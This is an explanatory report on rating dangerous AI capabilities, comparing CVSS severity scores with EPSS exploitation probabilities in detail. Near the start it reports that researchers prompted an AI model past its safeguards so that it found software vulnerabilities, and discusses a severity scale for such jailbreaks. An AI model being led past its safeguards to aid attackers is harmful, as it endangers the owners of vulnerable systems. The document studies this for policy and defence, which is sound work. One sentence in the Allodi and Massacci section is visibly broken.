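# Severity Ratings and Calibrated Probabilities in Evaluating Dangerous AI Capabilities

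## Severity, likelihood and risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They usually report the result as a named tier, such as High or Critical, which indicates the model's level of ability but not the probability of harm. A model that reaches one of these tiers triggers safeguards that the company set out beforehand in a safety framework. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

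Should the evaluation of a dangerous AI capability end in a severity tier or in the probability that a specified harm happens within a specified time? Software security uses both kinds of answer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers using the flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS came later, built by developers who thought severity was a poor guide to what attackers do.

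On June 12, 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it. Amazon researchers had reported a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it found flaws in software. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut off access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which such findings were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It had begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and cited CVSS as the precedent. Within weeks, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber replied in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* that its field had learned over two decades that severity scores are of little use without evidence of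 exploitation.

### Flaws, capabilities and uplift

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to read data or take a service offline. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps the public list of vulnerabilities, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry has an identifier such as CVE-2025-68613. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds more data to the entry, including a CVSS score.

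Exploitation means that an attacker uses the flaw against a real system, but the people who count it use a looser test. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the third version of EPSS, counted any recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Even so, sensors around the world picked up attacks on only 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities over six and a half years. Companies fix about 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a typical month, and the scores are meant to help them choose which ones.

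A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do specified harmful things, or help a person do them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By this standard, an impressive skill isn't automatically dangerous. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so most people still couldn't enrich uranium with its help.

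Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as opposed to accidents or to a model acting against its operators' wishes. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run filters alongside the models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards.

Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with, say, only the internet. The result depends heavily on the task. In one experiment that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In another, with 153 participants in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether participants completed the multistage work.

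Uplift also depends on the date, because other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers something new, but it would give them nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic also argued from uplift when it defended Fable 5, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had extracted.

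### Three quantities

Severity is how bad it would be if someone used the flaw or the capability. CVSS scores are severity ratings, and *Vulnerability Metrics*, published by NVD, the database that distributes the scores, states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk".

Likelihood is the probability that a specified event happens within a specified time. A "5% chance of a cyberattack" is close to meaningless because it specifies neither the kind of attack nor the period, so nobody could check it. Older safety fields are strict about specifying both. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation regulators' standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

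Severity and likelihood can move in opposite directions for a single flaw. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the history of CVE-2025-68613, published on December 19, 2025. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. At 30 days, the CVSS score, which they now took from the NVD's own assessment, was 8.8, and the EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. On March 11, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

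Risk is harm weighted by likelihood. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and EU lawmakers put nearly the same words into the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply:

expected harm = probability of the event × harm if it happens

Where several outcomes are possible, one does this for each and adds up the results. Here are two flaws in one company's systems, with invented numbers:

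| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS score | 9.8 (Critical) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| Loss if an attacker exploits it | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Probability of exploitation within a year | 0.1% | 20% |
| Expected loss per year | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Anyone who ranks by severity fixes A first, but B has five times the expected loss because it is 200 times as likely, while A's loss is only 40 times as large. A's probability would have to exceed 0.5% to justify fixing it first. Ranking by severity gives the right order only when the ratio between the likelihoods is smaller than the ratio between the losses.

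Multiplying severity by likelihood hides how large a single loss could be. A company that would go bankrupt from a $2 million loss might reasonably fix A first anyway, and a regulator may care more about one accident that kills a thousand people than about a thousand accidents that kill one person each. This is why regulators who set limits on deaths usually state several pairs of frequency and death toll, as Koessler and colleagues point out, instead of one expected value.

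The relevant quantity for an AI release is how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This is often called marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues describe a possible limit on it, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They call this a risk threshold, in contrast to a threshold on what the model can do.

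Uplift contributes to marginal risk, but it is not a probability. A model could give enormous uplift to people who never attack anyone. The resulting harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how willing and able they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a company has 100 software flaws and attackers will exploit 5 of them next month. The company can patch 20. It uses a score to choose which 20, and its choices include 4 of the 5 that attackers will exploit.

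- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens: 5 of 100, or 5%.
- Coverage is the share of the exploited flaws that the company patched: 4 of 5, or 80%.
- Efficiency is the share of the patched flaws that attackers exploited: 4 of 20, or 20%.
- Effort is the share of all flaws that the company patched: 20 of 100, or 20%.

In machine learning, coverage is called recall and efficiency is called precision. If the company had picked its 20 flaws at random, it would have caught one exploited flaw on average, for a coverage of 20% and an efficiency of 5%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a forecaster who predicts that attackers will exploit none of the 100 flaws is right 95% of the time but misses all five exploited flaws.

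The four quantities constrain each other:

efficiency × effort = coverage × base rate

Both sides equal the share of all flaws that the company patched and attackers exploited, which in the example is 4%. So when the base rate is far below the effort, efficiency has to be low, however good the score. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked at 38,368 vulnerabilities from 2025, of which 40 entered the KEV catalog in the 180 days after the researchers' cut-off, a base rate of 0.10%. Even if a team could examine 5% of the vulnerabilities and caught all 40, its efficiency would be only about 2%.

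A base rate applies to a specific event over a specific period. The 6.4% derived from the count by Jacobs and colleagues covers attempts that some sensor recorded over several years. The 0.10% covers new entries in a government catalog within 180 days, which are far rarer, so the two figures are consistent. Anyone who quotes a base rate for AI misuse will have to define misuse and state the period.

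Coverage and efficiency both depend on where the company sets the cut-off, so researchers often summarize the whole ranking with one number. They move the cut-off from the top of the ranking to the bottom, plot efficiency against coverage at each point, and take the area under this precision-recall curve. The area is 1 for a ranking that puts every exploited flaw first. A random ranking has an efficiency near the base rate at any cut-off, so its area is also about the base rate, which is 0.05 in the example.

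These measures test only how well a score picks out or orders the flaws. A probability should also be calibrated, meaning that attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% probability. The expected losses in the table above require calibrated probabilities because they are calculated from the probabilities' values, not just their order.

### The argument from software security

The case for moving AI evaluation from tiers to probabilities is an argument by analogy. Spelled out, it has four premises.

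1. Severity scores predict exploitation poorly. Jacobs and colleagues tested CVSS against the attacks that sensors recorded in December 2022 and found a precision-recall area of 0.051. Attackers were active that month against almost 8,000 of the roughly 192,000 published vulnerabilities, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.04.

2. A calibrated model predicts exploitation better. In the same test EPSS had an area of 0.779, and its stated probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies.

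3. AI capability tiers resemble severity scores in the relevant way: they rate how bad misuse could be and leave out how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues made this observation about AI companies in 2024. When the companies set their thresholds, they seemed to focus on whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm, and mostly not on the chance that it would.

4. What made the better model possible exists for AI misuse, or people can build it. For EPSS this meant a public list in which every flaw has its own identifier, and partner organisations willing to share what their sensors detect. Those partners supplied 6.4 million dated observations of exploitation, which gave the model plenty of events to learn from.

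Therefore, evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities should move from tiers to calibrated probabilities of harm.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. However much EPSS outperformed CVSS, AI evaluators would have no reason to adopt a similar method if their tiers already accounted for likelihood, or if nobody could collect the misuse records needed to train a model.

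## What a CVSS score measures and how poorly it predicts exploitation

Most of the evidence that severity scores predict attacks poorly concerns the CVSS base score. FIRST, the American non-profit that owns CVSS, publishes the formula for this score. Working through the formula makes it easier to see which complaints about the score are fair.

### Computing a base score

This example uses version 3.1, released in 2019. An analyst picks a category for the flaw on each of eight metrics, and every category except those for Scope has a numerical constant.

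| Metric | What the analyst decides | Categories and constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector | From where the attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
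| User Interaction | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether damage crosses the security boundary around the flawed component | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How far the attacker can read data, alter data or take the system out of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

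ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0 no matter how easy it is to exploit. If the scope changes, Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, two of the privilege constants go up, and the analyst multiplies the final sum by 1.08 before capping it.

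One example is a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user. The scope is unchanged, and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

FIRST labels scores of 9.0 and above Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low, so this flaw is Critical. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, found that this combination was the most common in NVD in January 2021, shared by 9,979 of the 73,446 flaws with version 3.1 scores.

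Nothing in the calculation is a probability. The four exploitability constants are multiplied together, as the probabilities of independent events would be, but they don't come from attack records. The formula then adds the result to the impact, whereas expected harm multiplies likelihood by harm. Suppose the same flaw were as hard to exploit as the categories allow, so that the attacker had to touch the machine, already hold administrator rights, wait for favourable conditions and get a user to cooperate. Exploitability would fall by a factor of 32, from 3.89 to 0.12, but the score would fall only to 6.0, because the formula would still add the impact of 5.87.

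Analysts also make pessimistic assumptions. FIRST tells them to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target system well, and to score the reasonable worst case across everywhere the software runs. This is awkward for widely used components. *CVSS is dead to us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), written by the maintainer of a library for internet transfers, objects that the library runs in countless environments and a single base score has to cover a flaw in all of them.

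Version 4, released in 2023, kept the 0 to 10 scale but changed the inputs. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, analysts now rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, which makes Scope unnecessary, and User Interaction has three categories instead of two. FIRST also replaced the formula with groups of category combinations that experts ranked by severity. Base scores remain pessimistic because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version 4 specification, combines them with default values set to the highest severity for everything that depends on current threats or the user's environment.

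### Arithmetic on ordered categories

The categories of a CVSS metric have an order but no defined distances between them. CVSS assigns 0.85 to a flaw reachable over the internet and 0.2 to one that requires touching the machine. People can agree that the first is worse, but it doesn't follow that it is 4.25 times as bad on that metric. Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, likened the CVSS calculation to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". They argued in 2018 and 2021 that neither evidence nor theory justifies the numbers or the formula that combines them.

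The choice of constants can change which of two flaws scores higher. Suppose two flaws have low complexity, need no user interaction, leave the scope unchanged and have high impact on all three properties. An attacker can exploit the first over the network but needs an ordinary user account, and it scores 8.8. The second requires local access but no account, and it scores 8.4. If the designers had given Low privileges a constant of 0.50 instead of 0.62, the privilege categories would keep their order, but the first flaw would score 8.2 and rank below the second.

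To set the formula's constants, experts at FIRST assigned severity levels to a set of real vulnerabilities, and the consultancy Deloitte & Touche then adjusted the constants until the formula roughly reproduced those levels. FIRST accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw that the experts meant to be High can score 9.3 and count as Critical.

Mell and colleagues, including Spring, later tested how well the formula matches its maintainers' opinions. They asked 12 experts from the CVSS group to compare, in pairs, the 66 combinations of categories that cover 90% of the scored vulnerabilities in NVD. The researchers merged the answers by a voting procedure and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that fully respected the merged order. CVSS differed from those scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. It put 65 of the 66 combinations in the right severity band.

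Mell and colleagues concede the objection, writing that "such math is invalid in most cases". They argue that the math does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws, since people can check a ranking against expert judgment without justifying the formula. So a security team can treat a score of 8 as worse than a 4 but not as twice as bad, and it can't use a CVSS score in an expected-loss calculation.

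This seems right, but the 12 experts maintain CVSS, so the test shows that the formula reproduces the views of the people it was designed to reproduce. Even among them, two experts gave directly opposite answers 14% of the time, on average, when asked which of two combinations was worse. The test also didn't involve any attacks. When CERT/CC designed its own alternative, a decision tree called SSVC, it ruled out calculating from qualitative inputs without justification.

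### Disagreement between raters

Analysts often choose different categories for the same vulnerability, although those who choose the same categories will always get the same score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who had been rating vulnerabilities with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant rated four of eight real vulnerabilities, using short descriptions written by the researchers.

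One flaw was in Adobe Acrobat, where opening a malformed PDF runs the attacker's code. About 60% of the participants chose Local as the Attack Vector, since the damage begins with a file on the victim's computer, and 40% chose Network, since the file usually arrives over a network. Another was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which code that an attacker plants in a web page runs whenever someone visits. Here 58% thought that visiting the page counted as user interaction, as it does under FIRST's guidance.

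Agreement on Scope was worse, scoring between 0.04 and 0.08 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to tossing a coin ten times.

A disagreement about a single category can change the score by a full point. If the analyst decides that exploiting the 9.8 flaw above requires action by a user, the score becomes 8.8 and the flaw drops from Critical to High.

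Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two flaws they had rated before, and 68% of these participants changed the severity rating of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings changed. So some of the disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

The researchers picked metrics and flaws that experienced users had told them were contentious, so these numbers probably overstate the disagreement about a typical flaw. Still, the flaws included the top two entries on MITRE's 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses, cross-site scripting and the kind of memory error in the Acrobat flaw. An older survey by Holm and Afridi (2015), which Wunder and colleagues cite, drew most of its flaws at random and used version 2 of CVSS. It found that 38% of the ratings differed in severity from NVD's.

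Professional organisations disagree too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares NVD's and CERT/CC's ratings of a flaw called CVE-2017-3211. The ratings matched on five of the eight metrics. CERT/CC thought an attack was complex, needed some privileges and would badly damage confidentiality, whereas the analysts at NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, thought it was simple, needed no privileges and would do limited damage to confidentiality.

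More experienced participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues did no better than others. Participants who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. The researchers mostly blame unclear metrics and guidance scattered over several documents, both of which FIRST could fix. Until it does, part of any CVSS score depends on who did the rating, and that part can't help predict what attackers will do.

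### Tests against recorded attacks

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) is the first large comparison of CVSS scores with attack data. Allodi and Massacci checked which of 49,599 vulnerabilities from NVD, scored under version 2, appeared in public records of attacks kept by the security company Symantec. Those records contained 1,277 exploited flaws.

They treated a CVSS score of 6 or more as a positive result on a medical test, with exploitation as the disease. The test's sensitivity, or coverage, was 78.7%, so it missed about a fifth of the flaws that attackers used. Its specificity, the share of unexploited flaws that scored below 6, was 44.4%, so it raised a false alarm for more than half of them.

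Allodi and Massacci also ran a case-control study, the design researchers used to link smoking to lung cancer, because NVD might be full of flaws in software too obscure for Symantec to monitor, or flaws unlike anything attackers use. They compared the exploited flaws with repeated random samples of similar NVD flaws. In the main results, which matched the samples to the exploited flaws on impact, sensitivity rose to 91.9% but specificity fell to 23.8%, so about three in four unexploited flaws raised a false alarm.

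In these samples, attackers had exploited 5% of the flaws that scored 6 or more and 1.4% of the rest. Allodi and Massacci call the difference, about 3.5 percentage points, the risk reduction from patching by CVSS score, and contrast it with 43% for wearing a seat belt. I think the comparison is too harsh.

since attackers had exploited only 5% of the higher-scoring flaws, and so the difference could never have exceeded 5 points. The same numbers make a flaw that scores 6 or more about 3.6 times as likely to be exploited as one that scores less.

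In a 2014 journal article, *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, the same two researchers concluded that fixing a flaw because of its high CVSS score was equivalent to picking flaws at random. Their 2013 counts suggest that CVSS does slightly better than random. Of the 49,599 flaws, 27,884 (56%) scored 6 or more. Patching a random 56% of the flaws would cover about 56% of the exploited ones, while patching those that scored 6 or more would cover 78.7%, or 1.4 times as many.

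Later tests with newer versions of CVSS and different attack data gave nearly the same ratio. Jacobs and colleagues also used their December 2022 data to calculate the results of patching every vulnerability above a given score. In March 2025, Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* repeated the calculation on about 239,000 scored vulnerabilities.

| Test | Scores patched | Coverage | Effort | Coverage ÷ effort |
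| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allodi and Massacci | 6 and above | 78.7% | 56.2% | 1.4 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 7 and above | 82.1% | 58.1% | 1.4 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 9.1 and above | 33.5% | about 15% | 2.2 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 9.7 and above | 32.3% | 13.7% | 2.4 |
| Empirical Security | 7 and above | 74.6% | 50.7% | 1.5 |

Random patching has a ratio of 1. Patching everything rated High or Critical achieves high coverage mostly because it means patching more than half of all vulnerabilities, or about 110,000 in the 2022 test. In the 2025 test, only about 6% of the vulnerabilities this rule selected had recorded exploitation in the next 30 days.

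Fixing only the flaws scored 9.1 and above is closer to what a typical company can do in a month, but it would miss two thirds of the flaws under attack. Choosing flaws by EPSS score covered 90% of the attacked flaws with the same effort.

Jacobs and colleagues found a precision-recall area of 0.051 for CVSS, but comparing it with 0.04 for a random ranking is slightly unfair to CVSS. The results for scores of 9.7 and above imply a base rate of about 2.8% (6.5% efficiency × 13.7% effort ÷ 32.3% coverage), not 4%. The most likely explanation is that the CVSS results cover a somewhat different set of flaws, since more than 73,000 were old enough that NVD had only scored them under version 2. At a base rate of 2.8%, a random ranking would score about 0.028, so CVSS does almost twice as well as chance, which is still poor on a scale that runs to 1.

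The people who ran the two later tests also build EPSS, and Empirical Security sells services based on it. This conflict of interest is less worrying because Allodi and Massacci found the same ratio years before EPSS existed. All three tests are also limited to attacks that someone's sensors or software detected. Allodi and Massacci point out that an attack aimed at one organisation is unlikely to show up in an antivirus company's records. If attackers save severe flaws for such attacks, CVSS is a better predictor than the tests suggest.

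CVSS scores predict exploitation poorly partly because the half of the score that measures ease of exploitation hardly varies. Allodi and Massacci found that almost all vulnerabilities scored between 8 and 10 on the version 2 exploitability sub-score, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Attackers also didn't simply prefer easy flaws. They used flaws of medium complexity mainly when the impact was high, which suggests that they put in extra work when the impact justifies it.

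The score also leaves out facts that predict exploitation better. In the 2013 case-control samples, a flaw with a score of 6 or more and a published proof-of-concept exploit had an 11.8% chance of having been used in attacks, compared with 5% for the score alone. If the exploit was on sale in a black-market kit, the figure was 81.7%. Even one fact about the type of flaw can predict exploitation better than the whole score. When Jacobs and colleagues selected every vulnerability that allows an attacker to run code, they covered 48% of the exploited ones at 17% effort. Their efficiency was 11.4%, nearly double that of patching every vulnerability with a score of 9.7 or more.

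### Faults in the score and faults in its use

Defenders of CVSS reply that it was never meant to predict exploitation, which is what these tests measure. FIRST describes the base score as a measure of severity and tells users to supplement it. Version 3.1 has temporal metrics, which cover factors such as whether exploit code is available, and environmental metrics, which cover how important the system is to its owner and what protections surround it. FIRST also says companies should weigh factors outside CVSS, such as monetary losses or threats to life. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most complaints come from people who treat CVSS as a "complete solution" instead of one tool among many.

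This defence of the base score is fair, but it poorly describes how people use the score. Jacobs and colleagues note that only the base metrics reach users at scale, because NVD doesn't distribute the others. Wunder and colleagues surveyed CVSS users and found that 59% used CVSS to prioritise vulnerabilities and 56% used it in risk assessment, but only 55% used the optional scores at work. Seventy percent said they would like to adapt the base score with at least one of the optional scores. Allodi and Massacci quote a US government protocol that told organisations to use base scores to help prioritise fixes, so users who misused the scores weren't always ignoring official advice.

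The failure to predict attacks is largely a fault in how people have used CVSS scores. They wanted to know what to fix first, and they had a severity score for every flaw and usually nothing else. The same could happen with AI capability tiers or a severity scale for jailbreaks if a government or a company has to act quickly and has only a severity rating to go on, even if nobody multiplies constants to produce that rating.

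Other faults are in the score itself and would remain even if users understood it better. Even as a measure of severity, it relies on categories that raters disagree about and constants that are hard to justify. Filling in the temporal metrics would also help less than the defence implies. One of them, Exploit Code Maturity, is meant to reflect how likely an attack is. The analyst multiplies the base score by a constant, which is 1 when attackers have reliable automated tools and 0.91 when no exploit code exists. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 and no known exploit code therefore gets 9.0, which is still Critical. Setting all three temporal metrics to their lowest values reduces the score to 7.8. For comparison, the EPSS probability for CVE-2025-68613 rose by a factor of 18 in about three weeks.

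## How EPSS estimates the probability of exploitation

EPSS scores can rise that fast because they come from a statistical model that runs every day on new data. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes five steps. The developers collect information about every published vulnerability, collect dated records of attacks, fit a model that relates the two, test it against later attacks, and apply it each day to the whole CVE list. The third version, released in March 2023, is the best documented, because Jacobs and colleagues published its data sources, settings and test results.

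### Records of attacks

Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation supplied the attack records for version 3. They run intrusion detection systems, which check network traffic for the patterns of known attacks, and honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to attract attackers. Jacobs and colleagues merged their reports into one yes-or-no entry per vulnerability per day. The entry is "yes" if any of the four organisations recorded an attempt to exploit the vulnerability that day.

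The 6.4 million observations behind version 3 are these "yes" entries, an average of about 520 days of recorded attacks for each of the 12,243 exploited vulnerabilities. The researchers use them to label the outcome of each 30-day forecast by checking whether the next 30 days contain at least one "yes".

Because any attempt counts, EPSS treats a single attempt the same as a worldwide campaign. Most exploitation is closer to the single attempt. The Cyentia Institute, the research firm that built the early versions of EPSS, studied how widely attacks spread among more than 100,000 organisations. Its *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) reports that attacks on half of all exploited vulnerabilities never reached more than 0.02% of those organisations. So an EPSS score of 90% means that at least one sensor will very probably record an attempt, which is a much weaker claim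 than saying that a particular company will be attacked.

The dates matter because attacks stop and start. By May 2024 the project had recorded attacks on 13,807 vulnerabilities. Cyentia found that half of these had been attacked within the past week, but a quarter had not been attacked for over a year. The label "exploited" alone would not distinguish between these two groups.

The developers don't use the KEV catalog as a label because CISA adds a flaw to it only once, after someone has exploited the flaw, and the entry doesn't show whether the attacks continued. They use the listing as an input instead. A listing might reduce later attacks, because defenders hurry to patch, or increase them, because more attackers hear about the flaw. The developers can estimate the effect from what happened after earlier listings.

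### Information about each flaw

Version 3 uses 1,477 features, meaning facts about a vulnerability that might help predict attacks.

| Kind of information | Features | What they record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whose product has the flaw, such as Microsoft or Adobe |
| Type of weakness | 188 | The standard category for the flaw, such as cross-site scripting |
| Keywords | 147 | Phrases in the public description, such as "remote attacker" |
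| References | 17 | How many web links the CVE entry has, in total and by type |
| CVSS categories | 15 | The analysts' choices on the base metrics |
| Security testing tools | 4 | Whether each of four tools can check for the flaw |
| Exploit code | 3 | Whether code is available on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether the flaw is on the KEV catalog or two other lists |
| Social media | 3 | Mentions on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days |
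| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

The researchers started with 28,724 features and dropped those that applied to very few vulnerabilities. Most of the remaining features describe the vulnerability itself and rarely change. The score changes from day to day mainly because of the other features, such as whether someone has published exploit code or people have started discussing the vulnerability.

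EPSS therefore uses the CVSS categories that analysts chose, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, but not the constants or the formula. For older flaws that NVD had scored only under version 2, Jacobs and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the version 3 categories. In tests, this model got all the categories right for about 75% of flaws.

The table leaves out daily attack records because EPSS uses them as labels, to work out how much weight to give each feature. This explanation comes from F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company that contributes some of the records. The public score doesn't use live attack data. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* advertises a paid product that adds it, so the company has a reason to stress the gap, but the gap is real, and a flaw that attackers began using this morning gets a higher EPSS score only once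 its features change.

### From features to a probability

The first version of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, used 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers had exploited 921 of them, or 3.7%, within a year of publication. To turn facts about a vulnerability into a probability of exploitation, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed number of points. The points add up to the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of exploitation divided by the probability of no exploitation.

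Their example is BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop software that lets an attacker run code from a distance.

| Fact | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Starting value for every flaw | −6.18 |
| Microsoft product | +2.44 |
| Exploit built into an attack tool | +2.00 |
| Exploit code published | +1.50 |
| Ten references in the CVE entry | +2.42 |
| Allows code execution | +0.57 |
| Works remotely | +0.23 |
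| Total | 2.98 |

Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.98) = 95.2%

If nobody had written any exploit code, the total would be −0.52 and the probability 37%. Unlike the constants in the CVSS formula, these points come from attack records. They are the values that best fitted the data on which of the 25,159 flaws attackers had exploited, subject to a penalty that kept the model small.

The points for each feature are adjusted for the other features. Attackers exploited 11.7% of the memory corruption flaws, about three times the average rate, yet memory corruption gets −0.20 points, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. This is likely because these flaws tend to have other features that already add points, such as published exploit code.

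In a logistic regression of this kind, a feature multiplies the odds of exploitation by the same factor for every vulnerability. Published exploit code multiplies them by about 4.5, whether the flaw is in Windows or in a rarely used program. Versions 2 and 3 replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees to remove this restriction.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, if exploit code is public, the next question might be whether an attacker can use the flaw remotely, and if so, whether the flaw is in a Microsoft product. Each path ends in a number of points, so exploit code can add many points on one path and almost none on another. A single tree predicts badly, so gradient boosting combines many. The software builds one tree, measures how far its predictions are from the labels, builds a second tree to reduce the remaining errors, and so on. It adds only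 a fraction of each tree's correction so that no single tree dominates.

Jacobs and colleagues used 65 rounds of this, with trees up to 20 questions deep. They also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but it did slightly worse, with a precision-recall area of 0.737 against 0.779 for the trees. The drawback of using trees is that nobody can check a score by hand, the way anyone could check BlueKeep's.

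### Testing against later attacks

Jacobs and colleagues split their records by time, because a fair test of a forecast uses only what was known when it would have been made. With a random split, the model would have trained partly on attacks that came after the ones it had to predict. The researchers trained the final model on data from November 2021 to October 2022 and left a one-month gap. They then gave it every vulnerability's features as of December 1, 2022, and compared its probabilities with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

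This is possible only because the project stores the date of every piece of information. FIRST points out that the developers need to know when a flaw was added to the attack tool Metasploit, not just that it is there. Otherwise, a reconstruction of December 1 would contain facts from later in the month.

The researchers compared EPSS with CVSS twice, first with the same number of vulnerabilities to fix under each system and then with the same share of exploited vulnerabilities covered. The table also includes two ready-made lists.

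| Flaws to fix | Effort | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS 9.1 and above | about 15% | 33.5% |
| Highest EPSS version 2 scores | about 15% | 69.9% |
| Highest EPSS version 3 scores | about 15% | 90.4% |
| CVSS 7 and above | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS version 3, 8.8% and above | 7.3% | 82% |
| Flaws in the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Flaws with a Metasploit module | about 1% | 14.9% |

EPSS covered 2.7 times as many of the attacked flaws as CVSS for the same effort. To reach the same coverage, a company would have had to fix just under 14,000 flaws using EPSS, compared with about 110,000 using CVSS. The lists were efficient, since attackers used more than half of the flaws on each list that month, but they were far too short to cover most attacks.

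EPSS also outperformed CVSS after release. Cyentia checked the scores published between March 2023 and May 2024 against the attacks that followed. At about 21% effort, EPSS covered 93% of the attacked flaws and CVSS covered 37%. This is better evidence than the test on December 2022 data, because the developers published these forecasts before the attacks and couldn't adjust them afterwards.

EPSS's measured lead over CVSS may be inflated because the same sensors supplied both the training labels and the test outcomes. EPSS could therefore learn those sensors' biases, such as which vendors' flaws they are set up to detect, while CVSS could not. A company whose attackers behave differently from those the sensors record should expect a smaller advantage from EPSS.

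Cyentia found that only a small percentage of the flaws attacked in any month had never been attacked before. The training data for version 3 covered the same vulnerabilities as the test and included a year of attacks on many of them. High coverage in this test therefore mostly means that EPSS can identify flaws that attackers will keep using. It is much weaker evidence that EPSS can predict the first attack on a new flaw, which is a harder problem and often a more urgent one.

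### The features that mattered most

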